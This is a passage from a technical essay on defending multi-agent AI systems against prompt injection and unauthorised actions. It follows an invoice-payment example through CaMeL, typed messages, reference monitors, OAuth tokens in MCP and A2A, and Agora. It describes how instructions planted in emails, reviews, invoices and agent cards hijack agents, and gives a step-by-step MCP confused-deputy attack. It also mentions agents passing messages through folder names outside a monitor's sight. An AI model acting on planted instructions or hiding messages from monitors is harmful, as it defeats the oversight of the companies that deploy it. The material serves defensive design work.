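A stricter design keeps the supplier's text away from any model that can act. In Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern from 2023, a privileged model receives only trusted instructions and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's results go into variables that the privileged model can pass along but not read. This is enough to summarise an email for a user, but it doesn't work when the next action depends on what the email contains.

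In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model return whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. It can return several values at once, but the researchers limit the length of lists so that nobody can encode a message in numbers. Free text, such as the description of a meeting, still travels only in sealed variables.

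In the invoice example, the quarantined model would read the supplier's document and return an invoice number, an amount, a payee from the approved list, and a yes or no on whether the supplier mentions a problem. Software would reject anything else. The purchasing agent would then compare the values with its order and write to the payments agent without having seen the note.

The researchers built three agents in this way. In the shopping test, the quarantined model turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10. In the calendar test, it turned emails into a list of time slots. In the programming test, it turned a bug report into a bug category, an estimate of the repair's size and the locations of suspicious code.

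| Job | Model | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying a product | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing a bug | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

GPT-4o is an old model and the attacks were simple, but the zeros follow from the design, because the model that acts never reads the reviews, emails or bug reports that carried the attacks. The shopping agent still reads the rest of a product's page, including the description, so the design would not stop an instruction planted there. The zeros also cover only planted instructions, and Jacob and colleagues state that false information can still mislead the privileged model. For instance, a dishonest reviewer can earn a product a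 score of 10. The shopping agent looks at the median score, so a hundred false reviews would affect its choice, though a single one hardly matters.

Typed fields made the agent worse at fixing bugs, because a bug report explains in prose what goes wrong and what should happen instead. Splitting the work between two models recovered some of the loss. A planning model that had never seen the report used the code and the typed values to write three repair plans in plain English. A quarantined judge that had read the report then returned only the number of the best plan. An attacker who controlled the judge could choose among the three plans but could not add text to them. The agent still fixed about a third fewer bugs than the undefended one, and finding a suitable schema took considerable testing.

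### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, builds on the dual LLM pattern by turning the whole plan into a program. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the program before anyone opens the supplier's document. Slightly simplified, the plan for an invoice might be:

```python
document = read_file("invoice-4471.pdf")
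bill = ask_quarantined_model(document, fields=["payee", "amount"])
if bill.amount == order_total(4471):
    pay(bill.payee, bill.amount)
else:
    ask_user("Invoice 4471 does not match the order")
```

A special interpreter then runs the program. When it reaches the second line, the quarantined model reads the document and fills in the two fields. The privileged model never sees their contents. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and keeps track of the labels as the program runs. Before each tool call, it can check a policy, such as a rule that a payee taken from a document must be an approved supplier.

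The supplier's document can influence whether the program pays or asks the user, because the plan includes both. It can't add another step, such as emailing the company's customer list. This holds even when a value is an open string, because the model that plans the actions doesn't read the value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL works without access to a model's internals, so a company could use it with rented models.

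The retests from 2026 confirm the protection, but also show that agents complete far fewer ordinary tasks with it. Ma and colleagues found that at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL on any of five models. The agents completed between 26% and 53% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63% to 90% without a defence.

CaMeL's protection against false data depends on its policies. In Choi and colleagues' test with GPT-5.2, 25.0% of the false-data attacks succeeded when CaMeL ran without policies, because the quarantined model extracted the wrong values and the program used them. A strict version stopped all the attacks. It treats a value as untrusted even if untrusted data only determined which branch of the program produced it. This marks so many values as untrusted that the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

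### CaMeL between agents

All three agents in the job-applicant example were running CaMeL without policies. Each kept outside text away from its own planning model. But the lead agent inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated that request as trusted instructions from a user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any team of two or more such agents, some request will let untrusted data shape another agent's plan, provided that the team has a tool that returns such data and agents can use one call's result in the next.

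Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents in two. The receiving agent's planning model reads an instruction in plain English. Anything that came from a tool travels separately, as named values that this model can't read:

```python
payments_agent(
    message="Pay the supplier the amount given for this invoice.",
    variables={"invoice": 4471, "payee": bill.payee, "amount": bill.amount},
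)
```

The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The instructions it does send can safely be in prose, because the sender's planning model wrote them before it received any outside data.

When each agent ran ordinary CaMeL, nine of the benchmark's 4,745 attacks succeeded, and all nine involved text passed from one agent to another. Multi-CaMeL stopped them all. The current interpreter can still miss some indirect ways that outside data affect an instruction. The tests also used no policies, so a fraudster's account number could still reach the payments agent in the "payee" field.

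Separating the messages reduced task completion surprisingly little. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, ordinary CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most of the loss therefore comes from having to plan before seeing any data. A company that already accepts this restriction within each agent will complete only slightly fewer tasks if it extends the restriction to messages between agents.

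### Tasks that need prose to cross

The tasks that agents can't complete under these designs are often the ones most exposed to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much they leave for outside text to decide. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request specified everything, such as a change to a stated address. The rate was 63.9% when the agent had to look up details, as in "pay the bill in this file", and 87.5% when the request left the action itself to a document, such as a to-do list on a web page. In that last case the document is supposed to give instructions, so a defence that separates instructions from data would stop the agent from doing what the user asked.

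A plan written in advance also fails when a reply calls for an unexpected step. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the lost tasks to this. In several cases, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the calling agent's program carried on with the wrong data. An agent that could read the reply might have noticed and asked again.

Closed fields can hold everything the payments agent needs to pay invoice 4471, so little is lost by using them. In a dispute, they can leave out useful information. Suppose Harlow Paper writes that half the paper will arrive late and offers a discount if the company orders more in January. A quarantined model could report "problem: yes", which would stop the payment, but it could not tell the purchasing agent about the offer unless somebody had already added a field for it. A person, or a model that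 can't make payments, would have to read the letter to consider the offer.

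## Which permissions can be enforced on a request

The payments agent should not pay whatever the purchasing agent asks, even when nobody has tampered with the request. The company may want it to pay only approved suppliers, or to stay under a daily limit. The company can enforce such a permission only if ordinary software can check it.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers call the component that makes these checks a reference monitor. The idea goes back to Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed that one of those users might be malicious and try to take control of the system. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions: the programs it controls can't alter it, they can't bypass it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test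 thoroughly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still lists these three conditions in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls.

A language model doesn't meet the requirements for a reference monitor. Nobody can work out from a model's billions of weights what it will do with every possible request, and an attacker's text can change its behaviour. If the company relies only on a prompt telling the payments agent to refuse payments above £1,500, it has no reference monitor for that rule.

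Anderson also distrusted the practice of hiring a team to break into a system and then repairing the holes it found. If the team fails, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure, because a better team might have succeeded. Prompt-injection benchmarks have the same weakness. By contrast, when a short program compares an amount with a limit, a developer can verify that it works for every amount.

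### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitors he studied watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break the rule. They do not know what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some definite bad thing never happens. A safety property meets three requirements:

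1. The monitor can judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

If *σ* is a run, *σ*[..*i*] its first *i* steps, and P(*σ*) means that the run obeys the rule, the last requirement is

¬P(*σ*) ⇒ there is an *i* such that ¬P(*σ*[..*i*])

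"Never pay more than £1,500 on one invoice" is a safety property, because the breach happens as soon as a payment exceeds the limit. "Pay every valid invoice eventually" is not one, because an agent that hasn't paid yet might still pay tomorrow. Adding a deadline, such as 18 December, turns it into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it. The monitor can block a bad payment but can't make the agent send a good one, and the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the agent. Schneider makes this point about a rule that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds.

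A rule can depend on earlier events if the monitor keeps a record of them. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in one that allows everything and, when the program reads a file, moves to one that forbids sending. Several monitors can also run side by side and together enforce all their rules, so the company could check the supplier, the size of the payment and the daily total in three separate programs.

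The formal rule may still cover less than the company meant it to. Schneider's monitor works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". OpenAI's agents used one such way when they wrote to each other through folder names.

### A payment limit on typed requests and on prose

Suppose the company's rule is "approved payees only, at most £1,500 an invoice and £5,000 a day". *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, describes a monitor that authorises subjects' requests to perform operations on objects. For payments, the monitor also needs the values in the request. If agents pass work to one another, it must also identify whose authority is behind the request.

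| What the monitor must know | For invoice 4471 | Where it can get this reliably |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who asks | The purchasing agent | A credential attached by the harness |
| For what action | Paying an invoice | The "action" field |
| On what object | Invoice 4471 from Harlow Paper | The "invoice" and "payee" fields, compared with company records |
| With what values | £1,200 on 16 December | The "amount" and "pay_on" fields |
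| On whose authority | The manager who approved the order | A signed record of the delegation |

The typed request contains the action, the object and the values. The other two must come from outside the message body, because the sending model writes the body.

Developers can write such rules in a policy language, which keeps them separate from the rest of the software so that people can review them. In Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon published in 2023, the rule might look like this:

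```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing-agent",
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.payee_approved &&
  context.invoice_total_pence <= 150000 &&
  context.day_total_pence <= 500000
};
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. It doesn't store earlier requests, so the company's payment software has to supply both totals, each including the payment under review. Without the invoice total, an agent could split a £2,400 invoice into two payments of £1,200.

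With typed requests, this check is exact. Four payments of £1,200 on four different invoices bring the day's total to £4,800, and all pass. A fifth would bring the total to £6,000, so the monitor refuses it, but a payment of £200 would still pass. The monitor must handle requests one at a time. If the fourth and fifth arrived together and it checked both against the £3,600 already spent, each would seem to bring the total to £4,800, and both would pass.

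If the request is in prose, a model first has to work out who is to be paid and how much. Suppose the company relies on a model to decide whether each paragraph complies, and the model wrongly passes 1% of forbidden requests. Out of 10,000 forbidden requests, 100 get through. The rate is only an illustration, and an attacker can do better than average by trying again. If every new wording has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 wordings succeeds is

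1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Rewording a typed request doesn't help the attacker, because £2,100 is over the limit however often somebody asks for it.

### The confused deputy

The check so far assumes that the agent making the request is the one whose permission matters. When agents delegate, this can go wrong even if every program works as designed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the company's billing records.

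Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Its authority to write the debugging output came from the user, and its authority to write the statistics came from Tymshare.

The payments agent could become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose the company also has a sales agent with no right to spend money, and the sales agent asks the payments agent to pay Harlow Paper £1,200. If the payment software checks only that the payments agent may pay approved suppliers, the payment goes through, and the sales agent has used the payments agent's authority to spend money.

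Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the conditions for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that a program can't forge and that both identify an object and grant permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for a file instead of the file's name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

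Capabilities would help the payments agent too, but a language model can confuse the authorities it holds more easily than a compiler can. If the agent held one capability for Harlow Paper's invoice and another for the payroll, text planted in the invoice might lead it to use the payroll one. Giving the agent only the capability it needs for the current request would be safer.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

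If the company puts its payment tool on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the payments agent's software is the client. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, but servers on the web that support it should use OAuth 2.1, the latest version of a common standard that lets a program act for a user at another service. The user approves the client, an authorisation server issues the client a token, and the client presents it with every request.

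MCP ties each token to one server. The client has to name the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. A dishonest weather server therefore can't reuse the token it gets from the company at the payment server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from passing the client's token on to a service behind them. If the payment server calls the bank, it needs a separate token from the bank's authorisation server.

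A token's permissions are expressed as scopes, short labels such as "files:read". If a token lacks the scope for a request, the server should refuse and list the scopes the client needs, and the client can then ask for a broader token. The server may choose these scopes according to the request's arguments, so it could require an extra scope for payments above £1,000. But a scope can't record how much the agent has spent today, so the server's own code has to enforce the £5,000 limit. When the client asks for a broader token, it should request its earlier scopes along with the new ones, so an agent that needed a wide permission once may keep it for later requests that don't need it.

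MCP servers can become confused deputies themselves. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes the case of a server that gives many clients access to an outside service but identifies itself to that service as a single program:

1. A user approves the server's access, and the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, giving an address that the attacker controls, and sends the user a link.
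3. The user clicks the link. The outside service sees the cookie and skips the approval page.
4. The server sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token.

The outside service can't distinguish the attacker's client from the legitimate one because both reach it through the same MCP server. The server can fix this by getting the user's consent for each client separately.

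These rules determine who may call the payment server, but not how the server shows the bank on whose behalf it is acting. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) notes that the protocol leaves that method to developers. Tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a blog post from May, says companies are improvising one. The July revision of MCP made six changes to authorisation, which Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) describes as clarifications of established practice. For example, a client must now check which authorisation server a response came from if the response includes that information. None of the six changes adds a standard way for a server to act on a user's behalf at the next service.

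Mindgard, a security company, points out that a proposal for tracking long-running tasks in MCP required servers to check permission on every task-related request, but the specification published in July omits the sentence requiring this. MCP's security guidance does require servers that use authorisation to verify all requests, and not to treat possession of an identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, as proof of who is calling. A developer who reads only the specification might miss these requirements.

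### Authorisation in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol for delegating work between agents, supports five ways for a caller to prove its identity, from a simple key to certificates on both sides. Each agent lists the methods it accepts on its card and must authenticate every request. Each developer decides what an authenticated caller may do.

A policy engine between two A2A agents can check who sent a request but not what action the sender wants. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), by an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, traces this limit to the message format. For example, a payments agent's card can state which permissions its "pay invoice" skill requires, but a request has no field for the skill it invokes, so the agent has to infer the skill from the content, which may be prose. The policy engine can apply exact rules only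 later, when the payments agent calls a tool by name.

AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares which skill, actions and resources its request involves. The purchasing agent might declare a payment of invoice 4471, and the monitor could check this before the payments agent did any work. The declaration may only narrow the sender's existing permissions, because otherwise an agent could gain a permission by declaring it. The payments agent must also refuse anything in the prose that goes beyond the declaration, such as a request to change the supplier's bank details. A model may fail to refuse such a request, but software could still compare the resulting tool calls with the declaration. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

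A2A also lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation. If the payments agent needs approval, it can pause and tell the purchasing agent why. The purchasing agent can then pause its own task and pass the request on until it reaches a person. A2A recommends sending any resulting credential straight to the agent that needs it, because every agent along the chain could read a credential passed back through the messages. Pausing does not grant permission, and approval for one step does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. The protocol leaves developers to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how somebody can withdraw it.

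The purchasing agent first has to find the real payments agent. AG2's *Card Signing* warns that an attacker who tampers with a card could send requests to another computer or remove the requirement to authenticate. Agents can therefore sign their cards cryptographically. Before signing, an agent puts its card into a standard form so that reordering the fields doesn't invalidate the signature.

A valid signature shows that the card hasn't changed since the holder of a certain key signed it. As Ghumare points out, the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind that key. A signature also doesn't protect against a dishonest signer, who can put a prompt injection in the card's description. Signing and checking are both optional. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to switch them on separately, so a signed card gives no protection if the client doesn't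 check it.

### Tokens that narrow at each step

A broad token lets an agent do much more than its current task requires. Several proposals would therefore attach narrower permissions to each delegated task. The IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an early draft of a possible internet standard, defines delegation as passing a subset of one's privileges to another agent or tool. If *A₀* is the set of things the manager may do, *A₁* what the purchasing agent may do for the manager, and *A₂* what the payments agent may do for the purchasing agent, then

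*A₀* ⊇ *A₁* ⊇ *A₂*

The manager might be able to spend £5,000 a day and let the purchasing agent spend up to £1,500 on an invoice. The purchasing agent could then give the payments agent a token for this invoice alone:

```json
{
  "on_behalf_of": "purchasing-manager",
  "delegated_by": "purchasing-agent",
  "held_by": "payments-agent",
  "action": "pay_invoice",
  "invoice": 4471,
  "payee": "Harlow Paper",
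  "max_amount": "1200.00 GBP",
  "expires": "2026-12-18T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The authorisation server signs the token so that no agent can alter it. AGNTCY's sample token has similar contents and also identifies a cryptographic key. The holder has to prove it has this key, so a thief can't use a stolen copy. If the payment software accepts only such tokens, the sales agent can no longer misuse the payments agent, because the sales agent has no spending authority to pass on.

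Software can check that each step narrows the permission only if the limits have a form it can compare. It can confirm that £1,200 is less than £1,500, but not whether "a printer for the new office" falls within "reasonable stationery costs". In AGNTCY, the goal that a user gives the first agent is written in prose, so it can help a person decide whether to approve an action, but the service that carries out the action can't check a request against it. Typed fields therefore matter for delegation even when the agents discuss the work in ordinary language.

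*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes translating permissions from natural language into rules that software can enforce and people can audit. A model could translate them once, before the work starts, and the manager could read the resulting rules. This is safer than having a model interpret every request, since the manager can catch a mistake before any money is transferred. But if the manager approves a faulty translation, the monitor will enforce the wrong rule.

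The payments agent could still use a narrow token twice before it expires on Friday, so the payment software has to record each use. A valid token also doesn't prove that the purchasing agent was right to issue it, since a forged invoice could have deceived that agent.

AGNTCY doesn't yet issue tokens like its sample. Its current software lets an administrator set rules for which tools an agent may call. Each rule allows a call, denies it or requires a person's approval. The software checks the rules at each call, so a change takes effect immediately, even for an agent that already has a token. But because the rules refer only to tool names, they can't allow some "pay_invoice" calls and forbid others. To enforce the £1,500 limit, the company needs a rule that checks the call's arguments, like the one in Cedar.

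### Advice from OWASP and NIST

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, included insecure communication between agents in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025. It advises developers to encrypt the channels, sign messages, prevent attackers from replaying old ones and have agents authenticate each other. It also recommends defining typed message schemas with version numbers and rejecting messages that fail validation.

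Most of this advice protects a message in transit, whatever its form. A signature proves that the purchasing agent sent a paragraph and that nobody changed it, but the payments agent still has to work out what is being requested. Following the advice on schemas makes the content checkable, but only to the extent that the fields restrict the values they accept.

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents. The paper sought comments on a possible project, asking companies and researchers how existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, could help to identify agents, limit their access and record what they do. It set no rules for messages between agents.

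### Whether checking every tool call is enough

A developer might object that the form of the messages hardly matters, because the payments agent can move money only by calling a tool with typed arguments. If a monitor checks every call, the agents can discuss the invoice in any language.

The objection is largely right about actions. If the 10,000 forbidden requests are all written in prose and the payments agent misreads or is fooled by 100 of them, each of the 100 still has to become a call to "pay_invoice" with a payee and an amount. The monitor compares those values with the limits and refuses every call that exceeds them, without having to interpret the prose that led to it. CaMeL also checks its policies at the tool call.

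Checking tool calls works only if the agent has no other way to perform the action. An agent that can run any command on a computer that stores the bank password can make a payment without the payment tool. The monitor must also identify whose authority is behind the call, or the payments agent will again act as a confused deputy. A check at the tool also can't detect whether the agent misunderstood the request. If the purchasing agent asks for £1,200 and the payments agent misreads this as £1,400, the monitor allows the payment because it is within the limits. With a typed request, or a token that sets a maximum amount, the monitor could compare the call with what was requested or authorized.

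The objection fails for disclosure, because the harm is done as soon as the other side reads the message. Suppose the purchasing agent is negotiating with Harlow Paper's agent and mentions that its own company is about to run out of money. This can do damage even if Harlow Paper's agent never calls any of the purchasing company's tools. Sending the message may itself be a tool call, and the monitor can check the recipient exactly, but the main argument is text that the monitor has to interpret.

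Typed messages make this easier but don't fully solve it. Schneider showed that rules about information flow, which limit what others can infer, are not safety properties, because nobody can judge them by looking at a single run. Suppose the purchasing agent tells Harlow Paper that payment will arrive on Wednesday. If it would have chosen Wednesday whatever the state of the company's finances, the message reveals nothing about them. If it chooses Wednesday when money is short and Monday otherwise, the same message reveals that money is short. A monitor that sees only "Wednesday" can't distinguish these cases, because they differ only in what the agent would have written in other circumstances.

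Blocking a message can also leak information. Stopping more runs never breaks a safety property, but it can break a rule about information flow. If the monitor holds back payments only when the company's account is low, Harlow Paper can learn about the shortage from the delay.

A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file. The company could forbid the purchasing agent to write to any supplier once it has opened the accounts. This would prevent the agent from passing on what it read, provided the monitor covers every way of sending, but it would also block harmless messages, such as a correction to the delivery address. A closed schema is a less drastic rule of the same kind, because it limits what each message can reveal while still letting the agent give a date or confirm an order.

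### Permitted requests that are still wrong

A request can pass every check and still be a mistake. The monitor would allow a payment of £1,200 to Harlow Paper even if the paper had never arrived, the purchasing agent had ordered the wrong kind, or a fraudster had changed the account number stored under the supplier's name. The checks do limit the company's losses. If an attacker took complete control of the purchasing agent, the company could lose up to £5,000 a day through this tool, or £25,000 in a working week, until somebody noticed.

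The company can turn some of these mistakes into rules. It could require a delivery record for every payment, or hold payments to any account that changed in the past month. But these rules would also stop or delay payments to honest suppliers who ask for a deposit before they deliver or who have just changed banks. Hardy had the same problem with Tymshare's rules for opening files, where each new permission made some secure program insecure and each new restriction stopped some legitimate program from working.

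When no rule covers a case well, the monitor can hold the payment and ask a person. AGNTCY argues that the person needs to see both the specific action and the goal they delegated, since neither alone is enough to judge by. For example, "Pay Harlow Paper £1,200" looks reasonable by itself, but a manager who had asked the agents to buy printer ink that week would want to know why they were paying for paper.

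## Designs that combine typed messages with free text

A manager deciding whether to release a held payment needs a prose explanation, while the monitor that held it needs exact values. Many systems therefore combine prose with typed messages. Some let agents switch between the two, depending on how often they make the same kind of request. Others put typed fields and a little prose in every message.

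### Agora's trilemma

The best-known system of the switching kind is Agora, which Marro, La Malfa and colleagues introduced in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). They designed it for large networks of agents that run on different models. They argue that no message format is versatile, efficient and portable at once. A versatile format can carry many kinds of message, an efficient one costs little to run, and a portable one takes developers little work to support.

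They support this with examples rather than a proof. Open Banking, a standard for sharing account data, is easy to support but covers only banking. The Semantic Web, an older project for describing knowledge in machine-readable form, can express almost anything, but developers have to program each agent for the vocabularies it will encounter. Natural language covers any subject and needs little programming, but running a model for every message costs far more than running an ordinary program. Agora avoids the trilemma by using different formats for different kinds of messages.

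An Agora message contains the hash of a protocol document, a list of places to download that document, and a body. The protocol document is a plain-text description of a message format and the meaning of its fields. Its hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, so two agents can refer to the same document without a central registry. When agents write ordinary prose, they leave the hash empty.

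If the purchasing and payments agents used Agora, they would proceed roughly like this:

1. The purchasing agent sends its first few requests in prose, and a model at each end handles them.
2. When the requests recur, the purchasing agent looks for an existing protocol document that fits.
3. If it finds none and the requests continue, the two models negotiate a document and store it where other agents can find it.
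4. Each model can then write a routine, a short program that handles its side of the exchange without calling a model.
5. If a routine fails or an unusual case comes up, the agents return to prose.

Marro and colleagues first tried this with two agents, one managing guided tours of London and the other providing weather forecasts. The agents agreed that a request would contain a date and a location, and that the reply would give the temperature, the precipitation and the condition (sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy). Agents can overlook cases just as human designers do, and this schema has no option for thick fog. Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043, compared with $0.020 for an average exchange in prose, so the protocol paid for itself on its third use.

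In a larger demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents offering services such as taxis and food delivery. An assistant looked for an existing protocol after three similar requests to the same service and opened negotiations after five. The run cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with prose alone. Prose still accounted for 54% of Agora's cost, checking whether existing protocols fitted for 22%, writing routines for 17%, and negotiation for 6%.

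The saving depends on repeated requests. A few of the assistants sent many more requests than the rest, so protocols were used often. A network in which most requests were new would save much less. The comparison covered only cost, so it doesn't show whether the routines' answers were as good as the models'.

### What has followed Agora

The Agent Network Protocol also lets agents negotiate formats, and adds a step in which they test their generated code together on agreed data before using it. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) concedes that negotiation takes time and depends on how well the models write code. It also leaves open how to reward agents for sharing the protocols they have negotiated.

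Later tests don't show a clear advantage for Agora. *ProtocolBench* (2025) compared four protocols using a team of a planner, a reader, a summariser and a judge. Agora came second for quality and third for success, behind A2A on both. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of negotiated formats. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) instead proposes a standard way to settle what a message means, and reports that resolving ambiguities with a schema was more accurate than letting agents negotiate freely.

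### Who reviews a protocol that agents wrote

Nobody reviewed the protocols in Agora's demonstrations. Marro and colleagues present this as a strength, since human work would make the system less portable. For payments, the lack of review is a serious problem, because a mistake in the protocol affects every later message. If two agents did not specify whether "amount" includes tax, their routines could misread thousands of invoices without a language model processing any of them.

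In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) rate Agora as high-risk both in operation and when protocols change. They point out that Agora has no required signatures on protocol documents and no global governance, that community moderation is inconsistent, and that agents may revert to outdated versions. The ratings are judgements based on the design, not counts of actual attacks.

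The warning that attackers could alter documents needs some qualification, because an Agora receiver can detect changes by checking each download against its hash. But a matching hash doesn't show who wrote the document or whether its rules are sensible. A model also has to read a stranger's document to follow it, which creates another opportunity for prompt injection.

A company could keep most of Agora's savings and still have a person review each new protocol. One review would cover thousands of messages, and software could then accept only protocol hashes on an approved list. The reviewer would also need to check the routines, since a routine can be faulty even if the protocol document is correct.

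The fallback to prose when a routine fails also needs a limit, because an attacker who can make the routine fail can move a request into the channel where exact checks no longer apply. If a routine fails during a payment, the request should be held until a person has reviewed it. *LDP* (2026), which describes a newer protocol, studied fallback behaviour only in simulation.

### Short messages with grounded facts

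Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, tested messages that mix typed lines with prose. In their game, four to eight agents collect wood, sand and stone on a grid and carry them to warehouses. Each agent sees only the nearby squares and can write to one teammate per round. An option called "Protocol" replaces the free message with three lines:

- a state line, which software fills in with the sender's position, load, goal and next action;
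- an observation line, which software takes from recorded evidence, such as a warehouse's location and remaining space;
- one short sentence from the model.

Software also rejects messages with coordinates, quantities or capacities that the evidence doesn't support. The table compares free messages with the three-line format when agents have a memory and choose whom to write to. A score of 100 equals the result of a planning program that can see the whole map.

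| Model | Score, free to three-line | Tokens sent, free to three-line | Tokens generated, free to three-line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 59.0 to 60.7 | 3,916 to 2,105 | 10,016 to 3,587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6 to 30.4 | 1,984 to 1,592 | 3,454 to 3,360 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.0 to 60.1 | 2,527 to 1,857 | 4,086 to 4,063 |
| Qwen-Plus | 59.8 to 62.1 | 3,548 to 2,167 | 5,342 to 4,436 |

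Scores rose by only one or two points, but agents sent 20% to 46% fewer tokens. The last column also counts the tokens that models generated while deciding whether to write and to whom. By that count, two of the four models saved almost no tokens. All four models are small or older, so the leading models of late 2026 might gain less or more.

The option made a much larger difference when five agents had to find a meeting time without revealing their calendars. They succeeded in 2% to 40% of cases with memory alone, depending on the model, and in 42% to 63.5% with the protocol as well. But the protocol also set a procedure: agents named broad periods, proposed times and then voted with ones and zeros. In one run without it, four agents accepted a time that suited everyone, and the fifth merely repeated the time. The leader never counted this as a yes, so the meeting failed. The result is good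 evidence for explicit votes but weak evidence about mixing fields with prose, because the protocol's messages contained no prose.

A precise report can also mislead if it is out of date. In one game, an agent carrying sand had read in a teammate's report that a warehouse had room for it. When the agent arrived, its own view showed no room. It blamed the contradiction on "a sync lag", trusted the report and tried unsuccessfully to unload. Chu and colleagues suggest that messages should show how recent their facts are. In the invoice example, a field recording that the warehouse had checked the paper should include the time of the check.

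### A gateway that checks before delivery

*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes an exchange where people's personal agents negotiate with one another through a gateway. Each message has an envelope that gives an identifier, the time, the sender, the recipients, the sender's capabilities and the limits of the user's consent. The payload names a schema for its type of message, such as a call for proposals, an offer or an acceptance. Before delivering a message, the gateway checks the sender's credentials, validates the message against the schema and applies a limit on how fast each agent can send. A separate policy sets how many offers an agent must wait for before it chooses one.

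In the longest test, 12 agents ran for 12 hours and completed all 806 rounds. Messages took 6.2 milliseconds on average, and 95% took 11 milliseconds or less. That time includes the gateway's checks, so a company could check every typed message before delivery with hardly any delay.

But the agents in these tests were scripts, not language models, so the tests don't show how the gateway handles a model's mistakes. In the two-minute runs under the strictest policy, the scripts exchanged messages but never accepted or rejected an offer. Lorenzoni and colleagues also state that schema validation reduces the threat of prompt injection, but they did not test this. An offer in LLM-X can include conditions, and if that field accepts any text, instructions planted there can pass validation.

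*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses a similar check between agents that do run on language models. The check also enforces rules that depend on the course of the negotiation, so an agent can't make an offer that relies on a deadline that has passed. Software returns a rejected message to its sender with an error, and the sender can correct the message. To support another kind of negotiation, a developer only has to supply a new schema and its rules.

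### The invoice message, field by field

The company could redesign its payment request so that everything the payments agent acts on is in a typed field. A note would remain for anything the designer did not foresee, but the payments agent would never read it. Suppose Harlow Paper's bank details changed yesterday:

| Field | Value | What software does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| action | pay_invoice | Accepts only actions on a short list |
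| invoice | 4471 | Looks up the supplier and its bank account |
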